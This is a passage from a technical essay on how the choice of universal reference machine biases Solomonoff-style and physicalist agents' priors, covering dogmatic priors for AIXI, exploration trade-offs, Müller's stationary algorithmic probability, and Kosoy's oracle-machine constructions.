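Suppose that G takes a million bits to describe on U, and consider a hypothesis that adds an exception to ordinary physics, in which the fine-structure constant changes once G receives only black input. The hypothesis is physicalist in form because it describes the world from outside, and its exception applies to any physical process that runs the program G on all-black input. Suppose also that the exception takes 40 bits, not counting the text of G, and that having this text available does not shorten the description of ordinary physics.

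The table gives the extra length of three such exceptions. Its last row uses the invented figure of 5,010 bits from the earlier camera example.

| Ordinary physics, except that the constant changes when... | Extra bits on U | Extra bits on U' |
|---|---|---|
| G sees only black | 1,000,040 | 40 |
| an unrelated program of the same complexity sees only black | 1,000,040 | 1,000,040 |
| one particular camera, specified physically, goes dark | 5,010 | 5,010 |

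On U, the exception for G has a prior weight 2^(−1,000,040) times that of ordinary physics. On U', the factor is 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. The covered-camera error occurs again, even though every hypothesis describes the world in physical terms and none contains a bridge rule. This counts as self-privilege because, as the second row shows, U' shortens the description of exceptions for only one program, the agent that uses U'.

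The 40-bit figure assumes that the ordinary hypothesis already contains a general rule connecting physical processes with the programs they run. Some such connection is necessary, since otherwise no program's output would affect the physical state. If the exception needed its own recognition rule of, say, 2,000 bits, the penalty on U' would be 2,040 bits, which is still far below a million but too large for the exception to matter.

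The million-bit penalty on U is not entirely secure either. A physicalist agent acts mostly on hypotheses under which the world runs G. In a small universe, the ordinary laws might produce a machine running G with a probability of only 2^(−1,000,000). A hypothesis that writes G into the initial conditions would then do equally well, because its extra million bits make it certain that G runs. With 40 more bits, it could also reuse the text of G in an exception. In a universe so large that the ordinary laws almost certainly produce G somewhere, the million-bit gap remains.

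A probability of one in a trillion is small enough for most purposes, and the corresponding figure for the Cartesian agent was about one in a thousand. But the definition of a universal machine does not require the exception to take 40 extra bits. A designer can give the condition "sees only black" its own short code, or even assign the whole exceptional hypothesis to the one-bit program 0, as with the string x above. If ordinary physics takes 1,000 bits on U, the exceptional hypothesis then starts with 2^1,000 times the weight of ordinary physics. The agent is practically certain that covering its camera will change electromagnetism, even though no description has grown by more than one bit.

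### How much the data correct

The standard reply is that such differences disappear as data accumulate. It rests on Solomonoff's error bound, which Hutter gives in a form that also covers random sequences. Let μ be the true distribution of the data, and assume that a computer can calculate it. At each step t, take the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next symbol, subtract them, square the differences and add them up. With h_t for the result and E for the average over what μ might produce, the bound is

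Σ E[h_t] ≤ K_U(μ) ln 2,

where the sum runs over all time. For a μ of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693, as in the deterministic case.

Changing machines adds at most c ln 2 to the bound. This is negligible for U', because K_U'(μ) exceeds K_U(μ) by at most one bit, which raises the bound only from 693 to 694. Half of the prior on U' is the prior on U, which gives a stronger guarantee that the total log loss on U' is at most one bit higher than on U, whatever the data. If the data include the text of G, the loss can be about a million bits lower. By the usual measure of predictive success, U' is therefore as good a choice as U and sometimes a much better one.

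Both results are about predicting sequences, and even there the reply leaves gaps. Applying it to physicalist agents is an extrapolation, because nobody had proved a comparable learning guarantee for them by 2025.

One gap is that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than typical compilers, as Hutter concedes. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, for any fixed finite length, a universal prior can distribute its probability over sequences of that length in any way. V gives a simple example. Suppose U assigns a run of 1,001 zeros a prior probability of 1/1,000, and let V's one-bit program print 1,000 zeros followed by a 1. After 1,000 zeros, V predicts a 1 with a probability of at least 0.999. If another zero comes instead, it rules out the one-bit program, and V makes the same predictions as U from then on.

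Hutter's remedy is to give the predictor all existing scientific knowledge before the new data, which makes the sequence long. This works when past observations bear on the question, but not when hypotheses differ only in their predictions about the future. As with the Cartesian agent, video from before the camera first goes dark doesn't change the odds of the exception for G, which remain 2^(−40) on U' and 2^(−1,000,040) on U.

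The error bound is consistent with this because it limits the total error, not when errors occur. Hutter describes a similar effect in plain Solomonoff prediction. After n ones in a row, the probability that the next symbol is a zero is roughly 2^(−K(n)), so it is higher when n is a simple number. If the ones stand for sunrises, the predictor assigns a higher probability to the sun not rising on day 2^20 than on a comparable random day. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, since people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000.

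On U', a number can also be simple because it appears in the agent's code. Suppose G contains a patternless 60-bit number giving the step at which its camera is due for maintenance. The number's complexity is at least about 60 bits on U, but on U' it takes only a short instruction to read the number and about 20 bits to say where it starts in G's million-bit text. The predictor therefore gives a break in the pattern at that step a probability perhaps billions of times higher than on U. The error bound allows this because such steps are rare and the probabilities involved add up to very little.

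### When the agent has to act

Small predictive errors can lead to large losses once the agent acts on its beliefs. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only for log loss, which lets a predictor hedge, whereas many real decisions require committing to one option.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI, the ideal Cartesian agent, follow any computable policy π. Their "dogmatic prior" gives a large weight to an environment ν that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, a state they call hell.

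The new prior is ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where the designer picks a small ε. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so their relative weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Following π is worth the same under both. Deviating is worth nothing under ν and, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π whenever it expects π to yield more than ε.

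Suppose ε = 0.01 and the policy is to always pull the left lever of a slot machine, which pays 0.02 on average, while the right lever pays 1 every time. AIXI values the right lever at 0.0099 at most, so it never pulls that lever. As with the covered camera, the false hypothesis concerns an event that has not happened yet. A technician will eventually cover the camera and refute the exception, but here the agent decides whether the test takes place, and its false belief keeps it from ever pulling the right lever.

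The theorem requires a computable policy, finite sets of actions and percepts, and a discount on later rewards that keeps their total finite. The policy's expected future reward must also stay above ε, because an agent with little to lose will risk deviating from the policy. The prior has to be built for the particular policy, so the theorem does not imply that an arbitrary reference machine makes AIXI dogmatic.

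A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to agents that care only about their first m steps. Each program on the altered machine starts with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all scramblings, every action has the same expected value, so any behaviour counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The result also fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

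The dogmatic agent does not violate any guarantee about prediction. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the truth, and it stays wrong only about actions it never takes. It is also optimal in Genewein and colleagues' sense, since no agent has a higher expected reward under the dogmatic prior. Under the original prior, however, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

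One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward, which succeeds at predicting sequences because no later punishment can deter it. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in a class of environments where they can always return to any state, if they look further and further ahead. Outside these exceptions, the problem extends beyond AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) generalises the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture ξ, by giving every environment a heavily weighted copy that differs only in punishing departures from π.

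For a physicalist agent, the length of a dogmatic hypothesis depends on the machine. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as input, so the condition "if the agent departs from π" is short. A physicalist hypothesis has to identify G first, which takes about a million bits on U and almost none on U'. The shorter description on U' would not by itself make the agent dogmatic. If π is simple and the penalty is again 40 bits, hell has a probability of about one in a trillion, which can deter the agent only from gains that are tiny compared with what it stands to lose. To make the agent dogmatic, someone would also have to build the machine to give the dogmatic hypothesis a weight close to that of the ordinary hypotheses.

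### Exploration as a remedy, and its price

Leike and Hutter trace the failure to a lack of exploration. AIXI tries something new only if its prior makes that look worthwhile, so a bad prior can prevent the observations that would correct it. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) had already reported a proof that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior performs optimally in the long run, even on average over time, in every computable environment. It also described an agent that achieves this long-run average optimality in every deterministic computable environment by adding bouts of exploration to a design much like AIXI.

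Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, went further with an agent called Inq, which explores more often when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. If Inq looks only a bounded distance ahead, the value of its policy approaches the best possible with probability 1 in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter had listed this goal as impossible, but the proof they relied on covers only agents that never randomize, and Inq randomizes its exploration. For the weaker goal of performing optimally on average over time, Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp, which succeeds with any reference machine by adding bursts of exploration.

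However, an agent of this kind has to try everything, including actions it believes to be disastrous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in a world where fatal mistakes are possible, so much exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates the agent with probability 1. Leike and Hutter had also warned that an agent can walk into a trap and still be optimal in the long run, because the best policy available inside the trap may be simple and nearly worthless.

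Making the agent part of its own model does not by itself remove the problem. The embedded Bayesian agent of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.99 to universes where it pulls the left lever and earns 0.5, and 0.01 to universes where it pulls the right lever and earns 0.1. When it considers the right lever, it excludes the universes where it pulls the left one, so it expects a reward of 0.1. It therefore pulls the left lever, even if the right one would earn 1. This can happen without any hypothesis that includes a punishment. If the agent's prior gives the true universe some positive weight, its predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth, but only on the history it actually experiences.

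The alternative to exploration is to exclude bad machines from the start, for example by requiring short compilers to and from some standard machine U. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths of the compilers for their two constructions, and the figures for U' follow from its definition.

| Machine | Extra bits to run U's programs on it | Extra bits to run its programs on U |
|---|---|---|
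| U', with G built in | 1 | about K_U(G), here a million |
| Dogmatic machine for policy π | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K_U(π) + K_U(ε), plus a constant |
| Indifference machine for lifetime m | m | K_U(m), plus a constant |

Limiting compilers to a few thousand bits in both directions would rule out U' if G is complex. It would not rule out a dogmatic machine for a simple policy such as always pulling the left lever. With ε = 0.01, U's programs need only 7 extra bits to run on that machine, and the extra bits its programs need to run on U are little more than a description of the policy. Leike and Hutter add that such a requirement only moves the choice to the standard machine used to measure the compilers.

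## Proposals for choosing a reference machine without favouring an observer

If theorists had an impartial rule for choosing the reference machine, they could exclude U', the machine with the agent's code built in, along with other contrived machines. Several people have looked for such a rule, including Solomonoff, who eventually gave up and defended the choice of machine as a matter of prior knowledge. Every rule proposed so far either fails to exclude U' or depends on some other choice of language.

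### Natural machines

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* assumes only that the machine is "natural", meaning that it does not make any intuitively complicated string look simple. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a machine that breaks this rule to a computer with a long arbitrary number wired into its hardware. They regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance that arises only in contrived examples. However, an engineer who wants good predictions has a reason to build U', so it is not just a contrived example.

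They admit nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". One criterion they suggest is that a natural machine has a short interpreter on a machine everyone has agreed to use. They also make the "short compiler assumption" that for any two natural systems, one short program on the first can run every program written for the second. If this is true, description lengths on all natural machines agree to within the length of that program.

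A limit of a few thousand bits would exclude U' in the running example, but the 2^30 bits that Hutter once thought might still be reasonable would easily admit it. Even the lower limit could admit U' if the agent's code were short. If G takes only 2,000 bits, U' needs an interpreter only slightly longer than that, yet moving from U to U' still raises the relative weight of the covered-camera exception for G from 2^(−2,040) to 2^(−40).

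Choosing the agreed machine is a harder problem than the limit. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the most natural machine would be a reasonable choice, but concede that this is circular, because calling a machine natural requires a standard of simplicity. Measuring each machine's simplicity by the length of its shortest description in its own language doesn't help, because any universal machine U can be altered to have a one-bit description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem lets us build the altered machine so that it prints its own full description when its input is the single bit 0, and runs U on p when its input is 1p.

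One proposal is to fix an intuitively natural reference machine, on the grounds that the exact choice among such machines has little practical effect and that a fixed reference point is worth more than an optimal one. Another is to argue about encodings instead of machines, since people may find it easier to agree on a natural code. A universal machine's output depends only on which machine it simulates and on what input, so choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a code for Turing machines. A code that lists each machine's rules in a standard order has the advantage of leaving no obvious place to hide G, but the preference for such a code still rests on intuition.

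Sterkenburg objects that arguments for one machine as the most natural look like arguments for particular inductive biases, that is, assumptions about which patterns the world is likely to contain. The proof that Solomonoff's predictor is universally reliable holds for every universal machine, so anyone who prefers one of them has to defend that choice on other grounds.

### Averaging over machines

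In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to replace this intuition with a calculation based on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. U' becomes U after reading the single bit 1, whereas U needs about a million specific bits before it behaves like U'. If one could turn this asymmetry into a weight for every machine, the weighted average of their priors would not depend on choosing any single machine.

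He defines a computer as a partial computable function on finite binary strings. Computer C emulates D via a string x if C, given x followed by any string s, produces what D produces from s alone. Fixing the first input bit of a universal computer therefore gives another computer, which takes the rest of the input, and at least one of the two possible bits gives a computer that is still universal. A random walk starts at a universal computer and at each step follows 0 or 1 with equal probability if both lead to universal computers, and otherwise follows the one that does. The weight of a computer would be the share of time the walk spends there in the long run, and these shares together would form the walk's stationary distribution.

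A toy version with only two machines behaves as Müller hoped. Suppose the walk moves from U' to U with probability 1/2 and from U to U' with probability 2^(−1,000,000). In the long run, the two flows balance, so U' has 2^(−999,999) times the weight of U. An average over the two machines would give almost no weight to U', the machine on which G has a short description.

Müller proves, however, that no stationary distribution exists when all universal computers are included. He constructs an endless chain of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which each Mᵢ reads i bits. If the bits are all zeros, Mᵢ turns into a fixed universal computer, and otherwise it turns into the next member of the chain. The probabilities of moving along the chain are therefore 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, and so on. Their product is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of never returning. Since every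 universal computer can reach every other, the long-run share of each one is zero.

Müller gives a second proof that covers other large sets of computers. Suppose a set stays the same when a computable one-to-one renaming of all output strings is applied to the outputs of every computer in it. Any stationary distribution on the set must then give a string and its renamed version the same probability. If the set stays the same under each of a collection of renamings that together can carry every string to infinitely many others, then every string must share its probability with infinitely many others. Every string would therefore have probability zero, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one, so the set has no stationary distribution.

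Some smaller sets of computers do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, the designer picks a reset word u of at least two bits and a universal computer that can emulate every other using strings that do not contain u. The designer then alters every computer to restart as the chosen one whenever u appears in its input. The random walk keeps returning to the chosen computer, which has a weight of at least 2^(−ℓ(u)), where ℓ(u) is the length of u.

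The chosen computer can be U' itself. This follows from Müller's example, though he does not discuss it. With a suitable reset word of 20 bits, the machine based on U' has a weight of at least 2^(−20). Another of his inequalities then implies that G takes at most 20 bits more on average than on that machine. If a program of 30 bits can copy G from the second tape, G takes at most 50 bits on average, compared with a million on U. His general bound does not rule this out, because for any set that contains both U and U' and has a stationary distribution, it allows the weight of U' to be anywhere from about 2^(−1,000,000) times to twice that of U.

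No such set can be the uniquely natural one either. Müller proves that if a set has a stationary distribution, so does the set obtained by renaming all its outputs, and for many renamings this is a different set. In his physical illustration, someone records the state of a box of gas as a binary string. One person might list the positions of the particles before their velocities, another might do the reverse, and the same state could have a different complexity in each format. (A physicalist agent's prior has the same ambiguity, although the bridge transform does not.) He argues that every attempt to remove machine dependence will run into this ambiguity and must therefore fail, but he does not prove this for approaches unlike his own. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. (Müller went on to develop a physics that starts from the observer, in *Law without law* (2017).)

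### Keeping only what every machine agrees on

Another option is not to choose a machine. *Realism about the external world* counts a statement as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. This suits a theory about the long run, but an agent has to act before then. Depending on the machine, the exception for G can have any weight from almost nothing to almost certainty, so no statement about the first covered camera would count as a prediction.

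An infra-Bayesian might instead treat the choice of machine as Knightian uncertainty, keeping the priors of all machines and judging each policy by its worst-case expected reward across them. This fails for a Cartesian agent because of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. For any policy and any ε > 0, some machine has a prior that is dogmatic about a policy with a different first action and gives the original policy an expected reward below ε. Every policy therefore has a worst-case expected reward of zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. A smaller set of machines might break the tie, but someone would have to choose that set.

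### Hardware, physical law and a human brain

Real computers offer a less abstract starting point. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the assembly language of a simple processor, meaning the language of its basic instructions, to be rather unbiased. Suppose a programmer invents a language in which the variable j already contains a long, complicated string. "Print j" is a short program in that language, but its assembly translation must include the whole string. By this standard, the million bits of G that U' keeps on its second tape would count towards the length of a description.

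This works only if everyone agrees where the machine ends and its data begin. The same treatise describes two equally valid ways of regarding a computer as a Turing machine. In one, the hardware supplies the rules and the whole memory is the tape. In the other, a running program supplies the rules and only the rest of the memory is the tape. For a computer that runs G, the first view makes G part of the data, so G adds to the description length. The second makes G part of the machine, so it adds nothing. The hardware is the same in both cases, so using the agent's own hardware as the reference machine does not settle whether G adds to the description length.

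A designer could try to treat operations as simple when the laws of physics, rather than the hardware, make them simple. Since G doesn't appear in those laws, a machine based on them alone shouldn't favour it. The designer would still have to encode physical states as strings, which brings back the ambiguity that Müller identified.

The more basic objection is that this proposal assumes physics is already known, when the agent is supposed to learn it. Suppose experiments favour the accepted laws over a rival by a factor of 2^50, and the designer uses those experiments to choose a machine that shortens the accepted laws by 50 bits. If the agent later updates on the same experimental records, it will favour the accepted laws by a factor of 2^100, because the experiments have been counted twice. If the accepted laws are wrong in some untested situation, the agent starts with too little doubt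 about that situation.

A human brain can also serve as a reference machine in principle. An immortal and perfectly reliable person in an empty room with an endless notebook could read instructions in English and write down a sequence of bits. This system is universal because the instructions can include any computer program, with an order to carry it out by hand. The order takes perhaps a few hundred bits, so no description is much longer on this machine than on an ordinary one.

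Some descriptions are far shorter when the reference machine is a human brain. "The miller's wife bewitched the cow" has 35 characters, or 280 bits at eight bits each. An ordinary machine would need a vast program to express the same idea, because it has no built-in concept of a wife, a cow or an evil intention. The witchcraft hypothesis still has to predict the data, though, and a sentence about a spell doesn't specify what each frame of a video will look like. Adding that detail takes more bits, so a good physical model can still do better. But when there are few data and the event is strange, an explanation in terms of people and their motives has a large advantage that comes from the structure of the brain.

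If the person in the room is also the agent, this machine resembles U'. Her habits and memories need almost no description because she is the machine that reads the description. One sentence is enough to describe an exception to the laws of physics that applies whenever she closes her eyes.

### The reference machine as prior knowledge

Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, recalls that he long regarded the dependence on the reference machine as a serious flaw and tried to find an objective alternative, but came to see this subjectivity as a desirable feature. Any statistician brings some information to a problem before seeing the data, and in his theory that information enters through the choice of reference machine. He gives the example of someone who has crossed a street twice without being hit by a car. Judging from that record alone, the person would put the risk at zero,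 which nobody would believe. He also notes that the choice of machine can change the results considerably when data are scarce, as they often are in AI.

This position makes the assumption explicit and lets a designer improve it. It also gives no reason to reject U'. A designer who knows the agent's code has that information before the agent sees any data, so by Solomonoff's reasoning it belongs in the reference machine. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland's proposal of an information vantage point leads to the same conclusion.

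Another defence of U' is that it only gives the agent early access to a text it was likely to read anyway. Suppose a Solomonoff predictor on U has just observed the million-bit text of some program. Nearly every hypothesis that still carries much weight had to reproduce that text, so it contains the text in some form and can reuse it with few extra bits. An exception that refers to the program now adds about 40 bits instead of a million. A predictor on U that has read G therefore treats exceptions for G much as a predictor on U' does from the start.

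The defence is weaker for a physicalist agent. Reading shortens the later description of any text, whether it is the agent's own code or someone else's, whereas U' gives only G a short description from the start. A physicalist hypothesis describes the world from outside and doesn't have to reproduce what the agent has read. If the universe is large enough, the hypothesis never needs to contain the text of G, so the million-bit gap between U and U' remains.

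Sterkenburg takes a position close to Solomonoff's, although he is more sceptical of the theory. He thinks the designer of a learning method should accept that it is biased and ask which situations it suits. He discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who sampled a neural network's parameters at random and recorded which functions it computed. Simple functions, as measured by a standard compression algorithm, appeared far more often than complex ones. Sterkenburg regards this as an interesting fact about those networks, not as evidence that they approximate the one correct simplicity prior. Similarly, a designer could check a physicalist agent's prior for bias towards the agent's own code without first deciding which machine is natural.

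### Neth's dilemma

The standard reply to language dependence is that predictions based on different languages will converge given enough data. Critics also object that nobody can compute these predictions, and defenders of Solomonoff induction usually reply that a computer can approximate them. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that the two replies conflict. Sterkenburg endorses the observation on which Neth's argument rests.

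The first reply is correct for the ideal predictors, though not on every sequence. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions of any two of them converge with probability 1 on the true probabilities, and therefore on each other. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two such predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

The proof of convergence requires each predictor to give positive weight to every computable process, which no computable predictor can do. Hilary Putnam discovered the reason in 1963, and Solomonoff also gives a version of the argument. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next bit to be the one the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. A computer can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

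Different computable predictors fail on different sequences, so they can disagree forever. Suppose predictor A always gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and B does the same except that it reserves a prior weight of 1/1,000 for the hypothesis that every bit is 0. If the data consist only of zeros, B gives the next zero a probability above 0.999 after 20 bits, while A still gives it a probability of one half after a billion. Sterkenburg points out that every computable method, including A, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. The convergence of the ideal predictors therefore does not justify dismissing the choice of machine when using approximations.

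Solomonoff defends approximation on practical grounds. One can test a predictor on data it has not yet seen, compare models by how well they compress the data, and keep searching as long as time allows. He considers it an advantage that the ideal is uncomputable, since every computable method has a blind spot and one can always find further patterns by searching longer. Sterkenburg's discussion of approximation contains an answer. The predictor has to stop searching at some point and give a number. If a computable rule determines when it stops, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, a computer cannot carry out the procedure.

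A different reply is to allow only approximations that assign positive probability to the same events, so that their predictions would converge as those of the ideal predictors do. But every computable predictor assigns zero probability to some computable sequence, so all the permitted approximations would have to exclude the same computable sequence before seeing any data. This assumption is reasonable for many purposes, but it goes beyond assuming that the world is computable, and someone has to choose it.

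The dilemma also applies to a physicalist agent with a simplicity prior, because K_U is uncomputable and any real agent must approximate its weights. Limited computation can make the choice of machine matter even more, because the agent may leave out a hypothesis entirely on one machine instead of just giving it much less weight. Suppose the agent considers only hypotheses of up to 10,000 bits, and ordinary physics takes 1,000 bits. On U, the exception for G takes about 1,001,040 bits, so the agent never considers it. On U', the exception takes about 1,040 bits, so the agent does consider it.

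### A rule against making the agent's code cheap

For physicalist agents, one could stop searching for the best machine and exclude only harmful ones. A simple rule would require the shortest description of G on the chosen machine to be at most 100 bits shorter than on a standard machine U. This excludes U', where a short program can copy G from the second tape.

The rule is too narrow, though. It allows the earlier machine that assigns the entire exceptional hypothesis to the one-bit program 0 and otherwise runs U. The exception for G takes only one bit on this machine, but the text of G by itself takes one bit more than on U, because no program can extract it from the output of the one-bit program. To exclude this machine, the designer would have to extend the rule to every hypothesis that refers to G.

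Both versions of the rule also refer to G. The designer has to supply the agent's code to specify which machines are forbidden, so a different agent would need a different rule. This is still self-privilege by the definition used here, because a condition on the prior treats one agent's code as special, even if the purpose is to stop the agent from favouring itself.

An impartial rule would have to apply to every possible agent. It might require that no agent's code have a description more than 100 bits shorter on the chosen machine than on U. But an agent's code can contain anything. Suppose a designer wants to build in a star catalogue that takes 50,000 bits to describe on U. Some possible agent has that catalogue in its code, and building it in would shorten the description of that code by almost 50,000 bits, so the rule forbids it. In effect, the rule forbids building in any substantial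 body of knowledge, including the kind that Solomonoff wanted the machine to contain. Like the short-compiler criterion, it also has the problem of needing U as a standard.

No reference machine can shorten every agent's description by the same amount. There are fewer than 2^1,000 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most that many agents can have codes that such programs produce, while there are about 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit codes. Any machine that gives some complicated agents short descriptions therefore favours them over nearly all the others.

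A more useful rule would allow knowledge about the world that any agent might use and exclude knowledge that picks out one agent. But an agent's code is also a fact about the world. Its developers may have published it, and other agents may need it to predict what that agent will do. Nobody appears to have formulated a rule that admits the star catalogue, excludes U' and does not mention G.

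## The prior over physicalist hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel's theory averages over a prior ζ. They suggested a simplicity prior but left the definition of a Solomonoff-like prior for physicalist hypotheses to future work. Kosoy told Filan that such a prior would not be hard to construct and outlined one way to do it. Nobody appears to have settled on one since. Ogren's 2025 revision changes which hypotheses the theory allows but does not specify their weights. Kosoy's more recent work is mostly about regret bounds, which limit how much a learner loses by not knowing the truth from the start.

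There are, however, several sketches of a prior, which differ in what a hypothesis must specify and in where the designer must choose a language. An observer-centred bias can therefore enter each one differently.

### Oracle machines

In the construction Kosoy outlined to Filan, oracle machines replace the Turing machines in Solomonoff's prior. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also query an outside source, the oracle. In a version Kosoy had earlier worked out for Cartesian agents, each machine receives the agent's history, an endless supply of fair coin flips and access to an oracle. The oracle's answers have no assigned probabilities, so she calls them "Knightian coin flips". Each possible set of answers produces one probability distribution over what the agent observes, and the hypothesis consists of all mixtures of these distributions. A program of length ℓ gets a weight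 of 2^(−ℓ), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Only programs that halt with probability 1, whatever the oracle answers, count as hypotheses.

For a physicalist agent, the machine would output a computational universe and a physical state. In the earlier example, a single program outputs 0 or 1. The machine queries the oracle for a bit and records it as the program's output. If the bit is 0, the machine flips coins to write state a with probability 0.9 and state b with probability 0.1. If the bit is 1, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Letting the oracle's answer vary, and then including the contributions with smaller weights, gives exactly the example's hypothesis.

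Suppose the machine instead flips a coin to choose the program's output. Its description has almost the same length, but the hypothesis is now Bayesian. Every complete distribution in its bridge transform has the world running the program. If the program is G, the hypothesis also distorts the agent's choice. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the contributions in which G acts as the policy prescribes. If G outputs 0 with probability 0.999 under the hypothesis, the contributions kept for a policy that chooses 1 have a total weight of only 0.001. If losses lie between 0 and 1, that policy's expected loss under this hypothesis is at most 0.001, so the action that is least likely under the hypothesis appears to have almost no expected loss. Kosoy has acknowledged that the evaluation of policies breaks down for Bayesian hypotheses.

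A prior built from oracle machines therefore needs a way to handle hypotheses that predict the agent's own choices. A rule against predicting G's outputs would refer to G and so treat the agent's code as special. A rule against predicting any program's output would avoid this, but no hypothesis could then include the fact that 7 × 9 is 63.

The list of programs, R, can also introduce bias. This follows from the definitions, although Kosoy and Appel do not discuss it. A computational universe is a list of outputs, one for each program in R, so a hypothesis can refer to a program by its position on the list. Suppose R contains a few thousand programs, including those that run G. A hypothesis in which ordinary physics runs G must link some physical process to G's position, which requires a way to identify G, such as its text. An exception for G can reuse this information, so it adds only the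 40 bits of the covered-camera example, even on the ordinary reference machine U.

The designer can prevent it by letting R contain every program up to some length, in a standard order. A single general rule then converts the text of any program running on a physical machine into a position on the list, so descriptions of ordinary physics don't need to refer to G. An exception for G must include enough information to identify G. A 300-bit fingerprint might be enough, instead of the full million bits, if no other program in the world shares it, but even 300 bits make the exception negligible. The drawback is that R is very large, with about 2^1,000,001 entries if it lists all programs of up to a million bits.

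Kosoy and Appel reply to the covered-camera problem by arguing that an exception tied to what the agent sees adds roughly the complexity of the agent's source code to a hypothesis. That is true only if the hypothesis can't use R to refer to G with less added complexity.

### A machine with two oracles

In later notes, Kosoy separated the agent's beliefs about mathematics from its beliefs about physics. The physical prior takes a computational universe y and returns a belief about α, the set of computational universes that the physical world leaves open. It does not refer to physical states. She sketched a Solomonoff-like version in which each hypothesis is a Turing machine M with two oracles and two extra tapes.

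Both oracles take the text of a program and return an output. One answers according to y, the actual computational universe, and the other according to a candidate, y′. One tape holds random bits and the other holds "ambiguous" bits, which have no probabilities. M has to decide whether the physical world is compatible with y′. If M answers NO, y′ is not in α. Running M on every candidate, with the same bits on the tapes, determines α.

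M may answer NO, which excludes a candidate, only if it has queried at least one program for which the two oracles gave different outputs. When y′ is the same as y, the oracles always give the same answers, so M cannot exclude the actual computational universe.

For the one-program example, M could start by reading random bits. With probability 0.6, it queries both oracles for the program's output and answers NO if they differ. With probability 0.4, it makes no queries and rules out no candidates. The world then runs the program with probability 0.6, as in the earlier calculation.

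The rule alone does not make a hypothesis coherent. Suppose M excludes output 1 when the actual output is 0, but excludes nothing when the actual output is 1. This describes a world that runs the program only if its output is 0. But the world's state when the output is 1 carries no information about the output, so the same state should also be possible when the output is 0. Kosoy therefore requires that whatever the physical prior allows for y with a set α that contains y′, it also allows for y′. Any prior in which α always contains the actual universe has a unique smallest extension that meets this requirement. In the example above, the extension adds the possibility that the output is 0 and the world doesn't run the program.

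M must make queries to describe a world that runs a program. If M simulated all of physics with its own instructions and never queried an oracle, it could never answer NO, and the world it described would run no programs. Now suppose y′ differs from y only in the output of G on one input. To exclude y′, M must query G on that input, which requires producing the text of G.

M has to write out in full every program it queries. It could contain the text of G, which takes about a million bits on U. It could also simulate a universe, find the computers in it, read the program stored in each one and query that program. If the simulated universe produces a computer running G, M gets the text of G without needing a longer description. An exception for G still has to identify G, so it still needs a long description. The two-oracle machine thus achieves what the oracle-machine construction could achieve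 only with an enormous list.

The result depends on two languages. The language in which the designer writes M determines M's length and hence its weight, while the language of M's queries determines the length of the text of G. If the query language abbreviates G to a single symbol, an exception for G is short, even if the language of M contains no trace of the agent. A designer could examine the language of M carefully and overlook the query language.

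### Weights on computational facts alone

Kosoy had also considered removing physical states from the original theory's prior. In a reply to a reader of the 2021 work, she suggested assigning weights directly to beliefs about pairs (y, α), provided that applying the bridge transform again leaves those beliefs unchanged. She thought this might be about the same as describing physics first and transforming the result, but that the right prior might still need Φ. Ogren's revised hypotheses have this direct form.

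The two approaches should give similar weights because their description lengths differ by at most a constant. Suppose a program of n bits describes a hypothesis that includes physical states. Adding a fixed program that computes the bridge transform and drops the states gives a direct description of n + c bits, where c is the same for every hypothesis. Conversely, a direct description is already a physical hypothesis if one takes the sets α themselves as the physical states. The argument assumes that Γ is finite and that a finite list of numbers specifies each hypothesis exactly.

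It also ignores computing time. With three programs that each output one bit, Γ has 8 elements and the substitution test covers 8^8 (more than 16 million) maps. An agent with limited time might be able to use a hypothesis in its direct form but not derive it from physics, or the reverse. Kosoy and Appel suggest that analysing Solomonoff-like priors with limited computation might require understanding how hard the bridge transform is to compute.

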